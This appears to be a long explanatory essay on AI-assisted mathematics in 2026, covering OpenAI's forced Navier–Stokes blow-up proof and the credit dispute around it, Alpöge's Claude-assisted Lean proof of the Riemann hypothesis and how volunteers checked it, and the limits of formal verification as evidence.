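Luis Martínez-Zoroa, Córdoba's doctoral student, took another route in his 2021 dissertation, building solutions from an infinite sequence of layers without computer simulation. Tao explains the strategy as repeatedly adding small, localised ripples to an existing flow. The flow amplifies each ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, and then the next, finer ripple is added. By 2023 Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba had used this approach to prove blow-up for a version of the Euler equations with an external force. The force needed for each layer was smooth, but the sum over infinitely many layers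 was not, and the Clay problem requires a smooth force.

The roughness of the force depended on the equation. For a fluid seeping through a porous material such as sand, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu describe a theorem of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa in which the force is smooth in space but only bounded in time, so it may change abruptly. The remaining task was to make the force smooth in both space and time.

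Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist employed by Anthropic, took up that task. They worked in a personal capacity and used several companies' language models. Buckmaster says progress was slow for most of a year, but by 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof for Euler. On 7 September, the night before OpenAI's announcement, they released proofs of blow-up under a smooth force for three systems: porous media, the Boussinesq equations (which describe, for example, fluids that rise when warm) and the three-dimensional Euler equations. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, called the work exciting and traced it to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster also credited them and said Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. He said one of his own three papers "can only be described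 as AI slop".

How much OpenAI's proof draws on this programme is less clear than the first reports suggested. Quanta Magazine wrote that both teams relied heavily on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, says that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa developed the approach the AI used, and that OpenAI's method resembles Buckmaster and Alpöge's. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the approaches appear to be different".

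In both constructions, a background flow amplifies tiny ripples on finer and finer scales, under a smooth outside force. According to Tao, the ripples in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method barely affect the larger flow that amplifies them, and the blow-up comes from the endless succession of layers. In OpenAI's proof, by contrast, the blow-up happens in a single shrinking vortex, and the ripples matter because they balance the larger flow's momentum. That idea is closer to convex integration, a technique for building solutions out of oscillations, and OpenAI's paper cites earlier Euler constructions of that type. Its survey of previous work also covers research on how waves evolve in rotating and shearing flows. It doesn't mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa, a strange omission for a proof of forced blow-up, whether or not the agents had read their work.

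Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa seem to have influenced the choice of target more than the mechanism. They had given people reason to think that blow-up with a smooth force was within reach, when most specialists were approaching the problem differently.

### Eighty-eight hours

OpenAI had been training its new model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems and decided to try the model on all the open ones, along with a few other well-known problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups and could message others in their group. Some groups received alternatives A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem, which require a proof that flows stay smooth, and others received C and D.

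The team also set the agents some easier problems, including whether solutions of the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. Nearly 100 agents worked on this for about 50 hours and found that they can. The result surprised OpenAI's researchers and persuaded them that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems. They moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler result, and switched them to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. Later the researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group of agents and pass them to the others.

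The proof arrived on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents had started. The Euler solution had taken 50 of those hours, so the final work on Navier–Stokes took at most about 38. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

The work on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion output tokens, roughly the length of a million books, and 2.7 million messages between agents. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the effort, put the computing cost at several million dollars. Company representatives said a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*.

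On OpenAI's account, people supplied no mathematical ideas, and the later prompts drew on the agents' own results. But people steered the work by choosing the problems and variants, deciding that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes worth a much larger investment, and arranging for good ideas to spread. Deciding which line of attack deserves more effort is part of research, and a human team made the most consequential such decision here. There is no way to know whether the agents would have done as well if somebody had started them on 1 September and left them alone.

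The run also doesn't give a fair success rate. OpenAI attempted all six open Millennium problems and announced a solution to one, but it withdrew agents from the other five halfway through.

### Who knew what

The dispute over credit began before the proof was public. Both sides agree that rumours about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work reached OpenAI, and that OpenAI then started its effort. They disagree about what else reached the company and how its researchers behaved afterwards.

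Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted a direction it had learned about from his work. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*, he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September to explain that the rumours probably referred to his own project, which had no official support from Anthropic. Three days later he spoke to that mathematician and Bubeck, and learned that OpenAI had a proof for Navier–Stokes with a force. He found this suspicious because "almost nobody" else was working on that approach. He also asked whether private material that he and Alpöge had entered into Codex could have played a role.

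He says Bubeck offered to let him write the paper announcing the full result if it credited OpenAI's model and Alpöge, who works for a competitor, was not an author. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, he also alleges that when he threatened to make the conversations public, Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?"

Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory" and said he had entered the discussions following academic norms, according to Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*. OpenAI says it contacted the two men only after finishing and verifying its proof, because it believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes and wanted to offer a joint announcement that recognised their priority. It offered to show them its prompts and, later, the proof. The company says its researchers and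 agents saw none of the two men's work before the men released it, and that nobody looked up their data. It acknowledges their priority for the Euler equations with a force.

OpenAI considers it unlikely that its models improved partly through de-identified data from the two men's use of its products, but it concedes that it can't rule this out.

Some of Buckmaster's suspicion has an innocent explanation. A team that tries every official variant of the problem will try the ones with a force, and needs no tip to do so. The differences between the two proofs also count against copying, as does the Euler result, which OpenAI's agents obtained without a force when Buckmaster and Alpöge had needed one. But the rumour was useful information by itself. A person who hears that a famous problem has just fallen knows that an attempt may pay off, and few companies would otherwise spend millions of dollars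 on an attempt lasting a few days. Nobody outside OpenAI can check what was in the training data, so outsiders have to take the independence of the result partly on trust. (Mathematicians also objected to OpenAI's decision to race an academic at all.)

### The version without a force

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force, both in unlimited space and in a periodic box. This would be a stronger result than OpenAI's, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* points out. Because zero is a smooth force, the result would establish C and D again. It would also show that A and B are false, which OpenAI's theorem leaves open.

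Anthropic's Claude models helped throughout. Buckmaster described the paper as "unpolished and heavily LLM-assisted" and said that after September the two couldn't risk waiting.

The paper came with about 600,000 lines of Lean, but the Lean proof has a gap that readers could miss in so much code. It assumes that a certain numerical profile exists, a particular shape of flow that a computer has calculated to high precision. Here is a much simplified outline of the theorem:

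```lean
theorem blowup (h : ∃ P, GoodProfile P) : FlowBlowsUp := by
  ...
```

The kernel can accept every line of such a proof even if nobody has shown that a good profile exists. It verifies only that if a good profile exists, the flow blows up.

Buckmaster and Alpöge say that they have the profile, but with the paper they released only its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file. When they release the file, anyone will be able to confirm that it is the one they had in November, but the hash doesn't show whether the profile works as claimed. They also held back the calculation that is supposed to confirm the profile. It uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain it, so that rounding errors can't invalidate the conclusion. For example, if a lies between 1.41 and 1.42, then a² lies between 1.9881 and 2.0164. The paper relies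 on a computed profile with strict error bounds, so it seems closer to the tradition that followed Hou and Luo than to the layers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

Faisal, writing the day after the release, adds that the team had not rebuilt its Lean package after a last-minute patch, and that Scientific American's first report quoted no outside mathematician who vouched for the result. Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* also reports that the proof had no official recognition. The unforced result is so far a claim by two people with a good record, and its most important piece of evidence is missing. A companion paper with Matei Coiculescu proves that the Euler equations blow up without a force, and readers can follow that proof without the code.

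The Clay Institute has not officially recognized OpenAI's proof. NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?* explains that a solution must first appear in a suitable publication, remain published for two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that the results without them could contain errors. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* mentions that people have since found flaws in some of these Lean proofs, and explains that experts must check whether a formal proof expresses the intended problem and whether it rests on non-standard assumptions.

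The number 722 is therefore a poor measure of how much new mathematics the model produced. The press counted a little over 300 findings. As with Aletheia's answers to the Erdős problems, some correct proofs may turn out to be already known or to answer the wrong question. OpenAI's model is much stronger than Aletheia and may do much better, but to find out, specialists must read its proofs as slowly as they read Aletheia's, and there are far more pages.

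Two of the results concern other Millennium problems. One is a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the interesting zeros of the zeta function lie on the vertical line in the middle of a strip. Mathematicians call a result "quasi-Riemann" if it shows that there are no zeros in a band of fixed width at the edge of that strip, a much weaker claim than the hypothesis itself. The other is a proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, a special class of geometric objects.

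Further announcements on 26 October concerned the Kakeya conjecture, about the size of sets that contain a line segment in every direction; the Exponential Time Hypothesis, about how quickly any algorithm can solve certain logical puzzles; and the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind modern particle physics. The official Millennium problem on Yang–Mills also requires a proof that the theory's lightest particle has a positive mass.

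If even a fair number of these results hold up, the model's range within mathematics is remarkable. Earlier models had done best on Erdős problems in number theory and combinatorics, so language models might have been suited only to such problems. The Navier–Stokes proof is a different kind of mathematics that requires controlling long chains of estimates over more than a hundred pages, and algebraic geometry is different from both.

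The range of these results is weaker evidence about whether discovery needs general intelligence. They are all theorems, and a system could prove theorems in every branch of mathematics without being able to do most other intellectual work. A model's success in ten fields also doesn't show that any one result required knowledge of the other nine. Proofs that combined distant subjects, as the unit distance proof did by applying number theory to geometry, would be stronger evidence. The Navier–Stokes proof draws on several lines of research, but nearly all of them are about fluids.

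The existing programmes matter because they had laid groundwork for both problems. In fluid dynamics, researchers had spent a decade showing that blow-up was plausible and several years showing that an outside force made it easier to construct. For Yang–Mills theory, Tadeusz Bałaban developed methods in the 1980s for controlling the theory on a grid of points as the spacing shrinks. The physicist Edward Witten discussed that groundwork in his remarks on the October result.

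Some of the evidence supports a sceptic's view that the model finishes what people have begun. Most human proofs of famous conjectures also finish earlier work, including Buckmaster and Alpöge's work on Euler, which nobody denies was a discovery. Finishing was difficult in this case, since Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa knew their own programme better than anyone and had not yet obtained a smooth force from it. The sceptic has a stronger case about the earlier step of recognising that a neglected approach deserves years of work when most specialists prefer another. Martínez-Zoroa took that step in his dissertation, and OpenAI's agents started five years later from a list of alternatives that already included a force.

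## The Riemann hypothesis, November 2026

Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website on 20 November 2026, the same day he and Tristan Buckmaster released their Navier–Stokes paper. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the note's main claim: "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis." Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859, and many people consider it the most famous in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes paper still lacked a crucial file, but the Riemann proof was complete in Lean, and volunteers confirmed it within about a day. Nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the proof from beginning to end.

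### What the zeros say about the primes

Near a large number x, roughly one whole number in log x is prime. Carl Friedrich Gauss used this to estimate how many primes there are up to any given point. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that his method predicts about 78,627 primes below a million, while the actual count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis limits how large such errors can become.

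It does so through the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

At s = 2, for example, the sum is π²/6, or about 1.645. Leonhard Euler showed that the same function is a product with one factor for each prime:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) × …

Each factor expands into a sum. The first, for example, becomes 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/4ˢ + 1/8ˢ and so on. Multiplying these sums together gives the term 1/nˢ exactly once for every whole number n, because n has exactly one prime factorisation. For instance, 1/12ˢ comes from 1/4ˢ × 1/3ˢ.

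Riemann let s be a complex number and extended the function to values of s for which the original sum has no finite value. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. It also has infinitely many other zeros, all with a real part between 0 and 1. The first two are near 1/2 + 14.13i and 1/2 − 14.13i. The hypothesis is that every nontrivial zero has a real part of exactly 1/2 and so lies on one vertical line.

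Riemann's exact formula for the number of primes up to x starts with a smooth estimate and adds a wave for every nontrivial zero. The height of each wave grows roughly like x^β, where β is the real part of the zero. If x becomes 10,000 times larger, a wave with β = 1/2 becomes about 100 times higher, and one with β = 0.9 about 4,000 times higher. Any zero off the line β = 1/2 has a mirror image on the other side, so a zero with β = 0.1 would imply another with β = 0.9. The errors in the smooth estimate are therefore smallest if all the zeros are on the line.

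Alpöge's proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are variations on the zeta function. One example, 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, is used to study how many odd primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 and how many leave 3. Below 100, 11 primes leave 1 and 13 leave 3. The generalised Riemann hypothesis is the claim that the nontrivial zeros of these functions lie on the same line as those of the zeta function, and mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming it is true. Some mathematicians use the name for the same claim about a larger family of functions, which Alpöge's proof doesn't cover.

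### A partial result in August

Claude had already attempted the problem that summer. Anthropic reported that an unreleased research version failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the proven lower bound on the share of nontrivial zeros that lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 copies of itself check its approaches, while people did little more than encourage it.

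James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told the magazine that there was "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis itself. Even a share of 100% would leave room for exceptions, just as non-squares make up 100% of whole numbers in the limit, although there are infinitely many squares. The November proof doesn't contradict Maynard, because it took a different route.

In July, Alpöge had already used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when other polynomials can reverse a set of polynomial formulas. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians verified the result.

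### Seventeen million lines and no paper

Alpöge worked on fluids in a personal capacity, but for the Riemann hypothesis he used an internal version of his employer's model. He released the result one day after Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq. Mint (2026) reports that he made the discovery late on 15 November and messaged Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to ask whether he could announce it. In the note he calls the timing "horrible" and says that a cynical reading of it would be wrong. Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann* reports his explanation that he had been obsessed with the problem since childhood and couldn't bear to wait any longer. Anyone can check the theorem by computer, so his employer's interest is no reason to doubt it, but it is a reason for more caution about his account of what Claude did, which can't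 be checked that way.

He released a Lean library of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that volunteers counted about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the library and found no comments explaining them. Alpöge later wrote that the code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

Alpöge had explained the lack of a paper by saying that a machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. Newspapers repeated the number, and Thomas Bloom remarked that it surprised him more than the claimed proof did. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge apologised a few days later and said it had been a joke. He finds large numbers funny and hadn't expected people to take this one literally. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* still gave the page count as fact in December.

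The number of lines is genuine, but it is a poor guide to how long the proof needs to be. Alpöge expected others to simplify the argument massively, "likely immediately". On 25 November a team at Anthropic released a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length.

### From Stepanov's polynomials to a chain of lifts

Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement about curves. The statement concerns equations in arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime p. Modulo 5, for example, the equation y² = x³ + 1 has five solutions. The analogue of the Riemann hypothesis is that the number of solutions to such an equation differs from p by at most a fixed multiple of √p, and for this equation the multiple is 2. André Weil had proved this around 1940 using much more advanced theory.

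Stepanov's method is to construct a polynomial that has a repeated root at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repetitions, so if every solution is a root at least 100 times over, there can be at most ten solutions. A root is repeated if the polynomial's derivative is also zero there. For example, (x − 3)² and its derivative 2(x − 3) are both zero at x = 3. This method is difficult to adapt to the original hypothesis because whole numbers have no derivatives.

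The new proof instead uses divisibility by high powers of primes. It works with automorphic forms, highly symmetric functions that number theorists use to encode arithmetic. An established operation called a theta lift turns one such form into another with different symmetries. The proof applies a long chain of these lifts, each of which makes the resulting forms more divisible by certain primes.

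The conclusion then comes from measuring the same thing in two ways. A simple relative of the method uses the fact that a nonzero whole number can't lie strictly between −1 and 1. If you can show that some whole number does lie there, it must be 0. The higher-dimensional version measures the volume that a whole family of forms spans, after an adjustment for divisibility. Let R be the error in a certain weighted count of primes, m the number of lifts, and H a huge quantity that nobody has to calculate. On a logarithmic scale and in much simplified form, the two estimates are

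H − (small errors) ≤ volume ≤ H − m·R + (small errors).

H cancels, so m·R is at most the combined errors. A longer chain therefore gives a better bound on R, but it also increases the errors, which eventually grow like m².

A simplified example shows why the length matters. Suppose that the combined errors from m lifts are x + m², so that R is at most x/m + m, and let x be a million. The bound is 100,010 with either 10 or 100,000 lifts, but only 2,000 with 1,000 lifts, the square root of x. The Riemann hypothesis requires an error of about √x, and by a criterion of Edmund Landau, even a one-sided bound of this size rules out any zero off the critical line.

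Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since written an outline of the shortened proof and a longer guide to the original. The proof draws on much of modern number theory. After a preliminary look, Terence Tao thought it used the full power of recent work on the Langlands programme, a network of conjectures linking number theory with automorphic forms. Bloom found it more algebraic than OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof of the previous month.

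### Who supplied what

Alpöge says he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", he writes. The dated steps in his note run from 6 October to 16 November, ending with the entry "GRH", for the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

Published readings of the note disagree about whether Alpöge or Claude thought of the chain. Hindustan Times credits Alpöge with finding it as a substitute for derivatives, and Claude with working out how long it needed to be. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) also mentions Claude as suggesting only the length, the square root of X. But according to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the whole idea of imitating Stepanov by a chain of theta lifts whose length grows this way.

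The difference matters for judging Claude's contribution. In the toy version, anyone who knows some calculus can find the best m once they have the bound x/m + m. The hard part is seeing that a chain whose length grows with x might work, and then controlling the errors along it. The unit distance proof also depended on letting something grow that people had kept fixed, the degree of a number field. Claude's contribution was modest if it only did the final balancing, but it did much of the proof if it also showed that the errors grow no faster than m².

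Alpöge's admissions about what he doesn't understand suggest that Claude did the harder work. He says he has not mastered higher-rank automorphic forms, which a long chain of lifts requires. In a footnote, he says that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He probably didn't supply the ideas in those parts.

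### A day of checking

The formal statement was unusually easy to check because Mathlib had contained one for years. It amounts to this:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. (The true zeta function is infinite at s = 1, but Lean requires some value there, so the definition excludes that point.)

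On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof and expressed "full confidence" in the result. By then, dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the library's final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers accepted the export, including two whose own reliability had been formally proved. These volunteers had checked the statement the day after the release, although some newspapers continued to write that nobody outside had done so.

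Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of the checks. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports, citing the log, that one checker, nanoda, accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another, con-leche, in just over three. A third, lean4lean, stopped on five files when it reached a step limit, then accepted them after Sutherland raised it. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a search found no `sorry`. Sutherland also checked the four theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, which don't appear in the communities' certificate.

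The certificate appeared slightly before all the checks had finished. It lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had examined the exported proof. But Maier writes that the kernel's runs over the full export were still unfinished the following morning, although Lean's own checker had accepted every file separately. Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in formalised mathematics, was still waiting for one of the official comparisons. The unfinished runs left little doubt about the proof, because no check had rejected anything and independently written kernels had already accepted the whole proof.

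Another test checks whether the formal statement means what it should. Guy Robin showed in the 1980s that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for every n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than e^γ · n · log log n, where γ is about 0.577. The inequality fails at 5,040, where the divisors add up to 19,344 and the limit is about 19,237. It holds at 10,080, where the sum is 39,312 and the limit is about 39,877. Volunteers combined Alpöge's theorem with an existing formalisation to get a Lean proof of Robin's inequality. The inequality doesn't involve the zeta function, so an error in Mathlib's definition of that function couldn't change the inequality's meaning.

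### Correct but not yet explained

Maynard told The New York Times that he was 98 or 99% certain the proof was correct. Mathematicians had hardly doubted the hypothesis, but "we really wanted to know why it was true," he said, according to Hindustan Times. He told the BBC he was "super excited" that somebody had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. He also said that no human fully understood it yet.

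Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that one doesn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge with Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. Calegari argued that Alpöge had taken the right book off the shelf and had not claimed to have written it in the traditional sense. Conrad's objection would be stronger if Alpöge had hidden the limits of his understanding or asked people to trust him. Releasing the code also let others start explaining the proof, and within days they had a much shorter proof to work from.

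Alpöge's announcement immediately prompted Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, to release his own claimed proof of the same theorem, although he considered the paper incomplete. He had worked on the generalised hypothesis for twelve years without using AI. The paper has gaps and no Lean version.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to give Alpöge its million-dollar prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era" (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The institute's usual two-year wait also applies, and it can't begin until somebody publishes a suitable account of the proof. Mathematicians may understand the proof well by the end of the wait, but that won't settle how to divide the credit between a person and a model.

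### How much to credit to Claude

The result is new, and its correctness is about as certain as a proof of this length can be. The doubts concern the system and the human contribution. Claude is a general-purpose model, but Alpöge doesn't say in his note which version he used, so outsiders can't tell how much extra mathematical training it had. He and Claude wrote the argument in Lean, which would have exposed mistakes along the way, but outsiders don't know how many attempts failed. The cost is also unknown. Știrile ProTV's *Un matematician a rezolvat o problemă veche de 160 de ani* reports a BBC estimate that AI companies spend tens of millions of dollars on computing for famous problems, but gives no figure for this one.

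People chose the problem and, at least in outline, the approach, so someone who thinks discovery needs general intelligence can say that Alpöge supplied it. But his general intelligence doesn't explain how the pair got through mathematics that he says he had not mastered. If his account is right, Claude worked through that part largely without an expert's help. The unit distance proof is harder to explain by a person's general intelligence, because OpenAI says nobody suggested a method.

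That account comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes the model and based part of the account on a machine's summary. The conversations between Alpöge and Claude from October and November would be better evidence, because they would show who first proposed the chain and what information Claude had when it chose the length.

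## Whether formal verification makes mathematics a special case

Some people conclude that success in mathematics is weak evidence about discovery in other sciences, because a computer can check a formal proof almost perfectly and with little computation. A system can therefore make attempts around the clock, discard the failures and train on the successes without human supervision. Volunteers confirmed the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about a day, although nobody could explain how the proof worked. Most sciences have no such check, and biologists can't test a new drug that way.

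Someone who thinks discovery needs general intelligence can use this argument to treat mathematics as an exception. On this view, a good checker makes up for poor judgement in mathematics, but a biologist still needs good judgement. This narrows the original claim, which covered all discovery. Narrowing it this way is reasonable because it specifies in advance the fields where general intelligence should still be necessary. Whether the exception is justified depends on how much checking contributed to the successes in mathematics and how much its absence hinders other fields.

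### What a perfect checker is worth

Suppose each of a model's attempts at a problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The chance that 5,000 independent attempts all fail is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%. If a perfect checker tests every attempt, the model will therefore solve the problem about 99.3% of the time, even though about 99.9% of its attempts are wrong.

Now suppose the checker passes 1% of the wrong attempts. About five of the 5,000 attempts are right, and about 50 wrong ones also pass, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right. Somebody has to read all of the roughly 55 accepted answers to find the right ones, and a model that trains on them learns from about ten bad arguments for every sound one.

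The next table shows how the result changes with the quality of the attempts and the checker, assuming the checker never rejects a right answer.

| Attempts that are right | Wrong attempts that pass | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | None | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 92% |

In the third row, the checker is 100 times stricter. Two independent checks that each pass 1% of wrong attempts would be that strict together, but real checks are rarely independent. A language model that accepts a wrong but plausible argument once may well accept it again. The attempts may not be independent either, because a model can repeat the same mistake 5,000 times.

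The last row has a better model than the second row, but its checker is no better. A near-perfect checker therefore matters most when the model is weak, and the special-case argument becomes less convincing as models improve.

A checker also can't supply the attempts. If only one attempt in a million is right, 5,000 attempts have about a 0.5% chance of including a correct one. A 20-step proof with ten plausible moves at each step has 10²⁰ possible sequences, and a computer checking a million a second would need about three million years to try them all. If something narrows the choice to two moves per step, only about a million sequences remain, which take about a second to check. The mathematical ability lies in that narrowing, which Lean doesn't do. DeepMind's proof-search agent could consult Lean at every step, yet it resolved only nine of the 353 Erdős statements it tried, as Adamczewski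 and Bloom note.

### Where the check came in

The argument that formal verification makes mathematics a special case doesn't distinguish between three uses of a check. Developers can use a check to train a system, the system can use one during its search, and people can use one on the finished proof. The cases differ in all three respects.

| Case | In training | During the search | Afterwards |
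|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, 2024 | Lean | Lean | Lean |
| OpenAI's and Google's olympiad models, 2025 | Not disclosed | No formal check | Human markers |
| AlphaEvolve | No special training | A scoring program | Exact calculation or human proof |
| GPT-5's search for Erdős solutions | Not disclosed | No formal check | People read the papers |
| GPT-5.2 Pro on Problem 728 | Not disclosed | No formal check | Lean |
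| DeepMind's proof-search agent, 2026 | Lean, for AlphaProof | Lean | Lean, then people who checked the statements |
| Unit distance disproof | Not disclosed | No formal check reported | AI graders, then specialists |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | Not disclosed | No formal check reported | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis | Not disclosed | Lean | Lean and independent checkers |

AlphaProof fits the argument best, because it learned from proofs that Lean had accepted. DeepMind's later agent also relied on Lean throughout. According to *OEIS Open*, all copies of the agent shared a store of AlphaProof's results to avoid repeating work.

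The idea that formal verification makes mathematics a special case fits the 2025 olympiad models less well. They didn't use Lean during the contest, but they may still have been trained with automatic checks. Alexander Wei said that OpenAI had gone beyond clear-cut verifiable rewards, which suggests that it had used such rewards as well. But an automatic reward can come from an answer key instead of a formal proof, and physics and chemistry textbooks have answer keys too. So if these models depended on automatic rewards, that kind of training is much less specific to mathematics than Lean is.

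The unit distance disproof is the hardest case for the argument. When Kevin Buzzard heard of what appears to be this counterexample, he first asked whether anybody had formalised it in Lean, and nobody had, according to an extract from his post in skybrian-links' *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. OpenAI's AI graders can make mistakes, so they could have been useful only if enough of the attempts they passed were sound. OpenAI hasn't said how many attempts there were, so it is unclear whether the model resembled the second row or the last row of the first table.

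For the Riemann proof, by contrast, Lean may well have been indispensable. A person can't keep track of 17 million lines of reasoning, and a model working for weeks would probably have built on some early mistake if nothing had caught it.

### Four questions about a Lean proof

Even in mathematics, the check covers less than the phrase "verified in Lean" suggests. Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), published on 12 November, eight days before the Riemann announcement, lists four questions to ask about such a claim, paraphrased below.

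1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a careless Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ whenever a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice the mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A misformalisation that makes a problem easier is more dangerous, because a proof of the easier statement will compile.

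In November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave a Lean version of Erdős Problem 124 to Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, which found a proof without further help. Early announcements described the proof as the solution to a conjecture from the 1990s. The problem starts with several different bases, each at least 3, such that adding up 1/(d − 1) for each base d gives at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, using each power of each base at most once.

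The difficulty of the problem depends on whether 1 counts as a power. Aristotle's version allowed it, once for each base, which makes the proof short. The powers of d below any number x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding this over all the bases gives at least x − 1. So if you list all the powers in order, each is at most 1 more than the sum of those before it. The list for 3, 4 and 7 begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. Each new power extends the run of reachable numbers without leaving a gap, so every whole number is reachable.

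The conjecture that Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li had published excludes 1 and can also exclude other low powers. The list for the same bases then begins 3, 4, 7, 9, and the argument fails at once because no terms add up to 5. That conjecture remained open. The kernel correctly accepted the proof of the Lean version, but it is debatable whether that version mistranslated Erdős's question or faithfully translated a careless one, since he seems to have caused some of the confusion himself by restating the problem loosely in later papers.

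Checking a statement can take a lot of work. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check because Mathlib already contained a definition that experts had examined, but a recent Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib, according to Xena. The start-up Axiom Math has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked those for all the exceptional groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is decent evidence, because a random mistake in stating a true theorem of this size would probably make the statement false. But readers must still trust definitions that may not have been fully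 checked, and formal verification was meant to replace that kind of trust.

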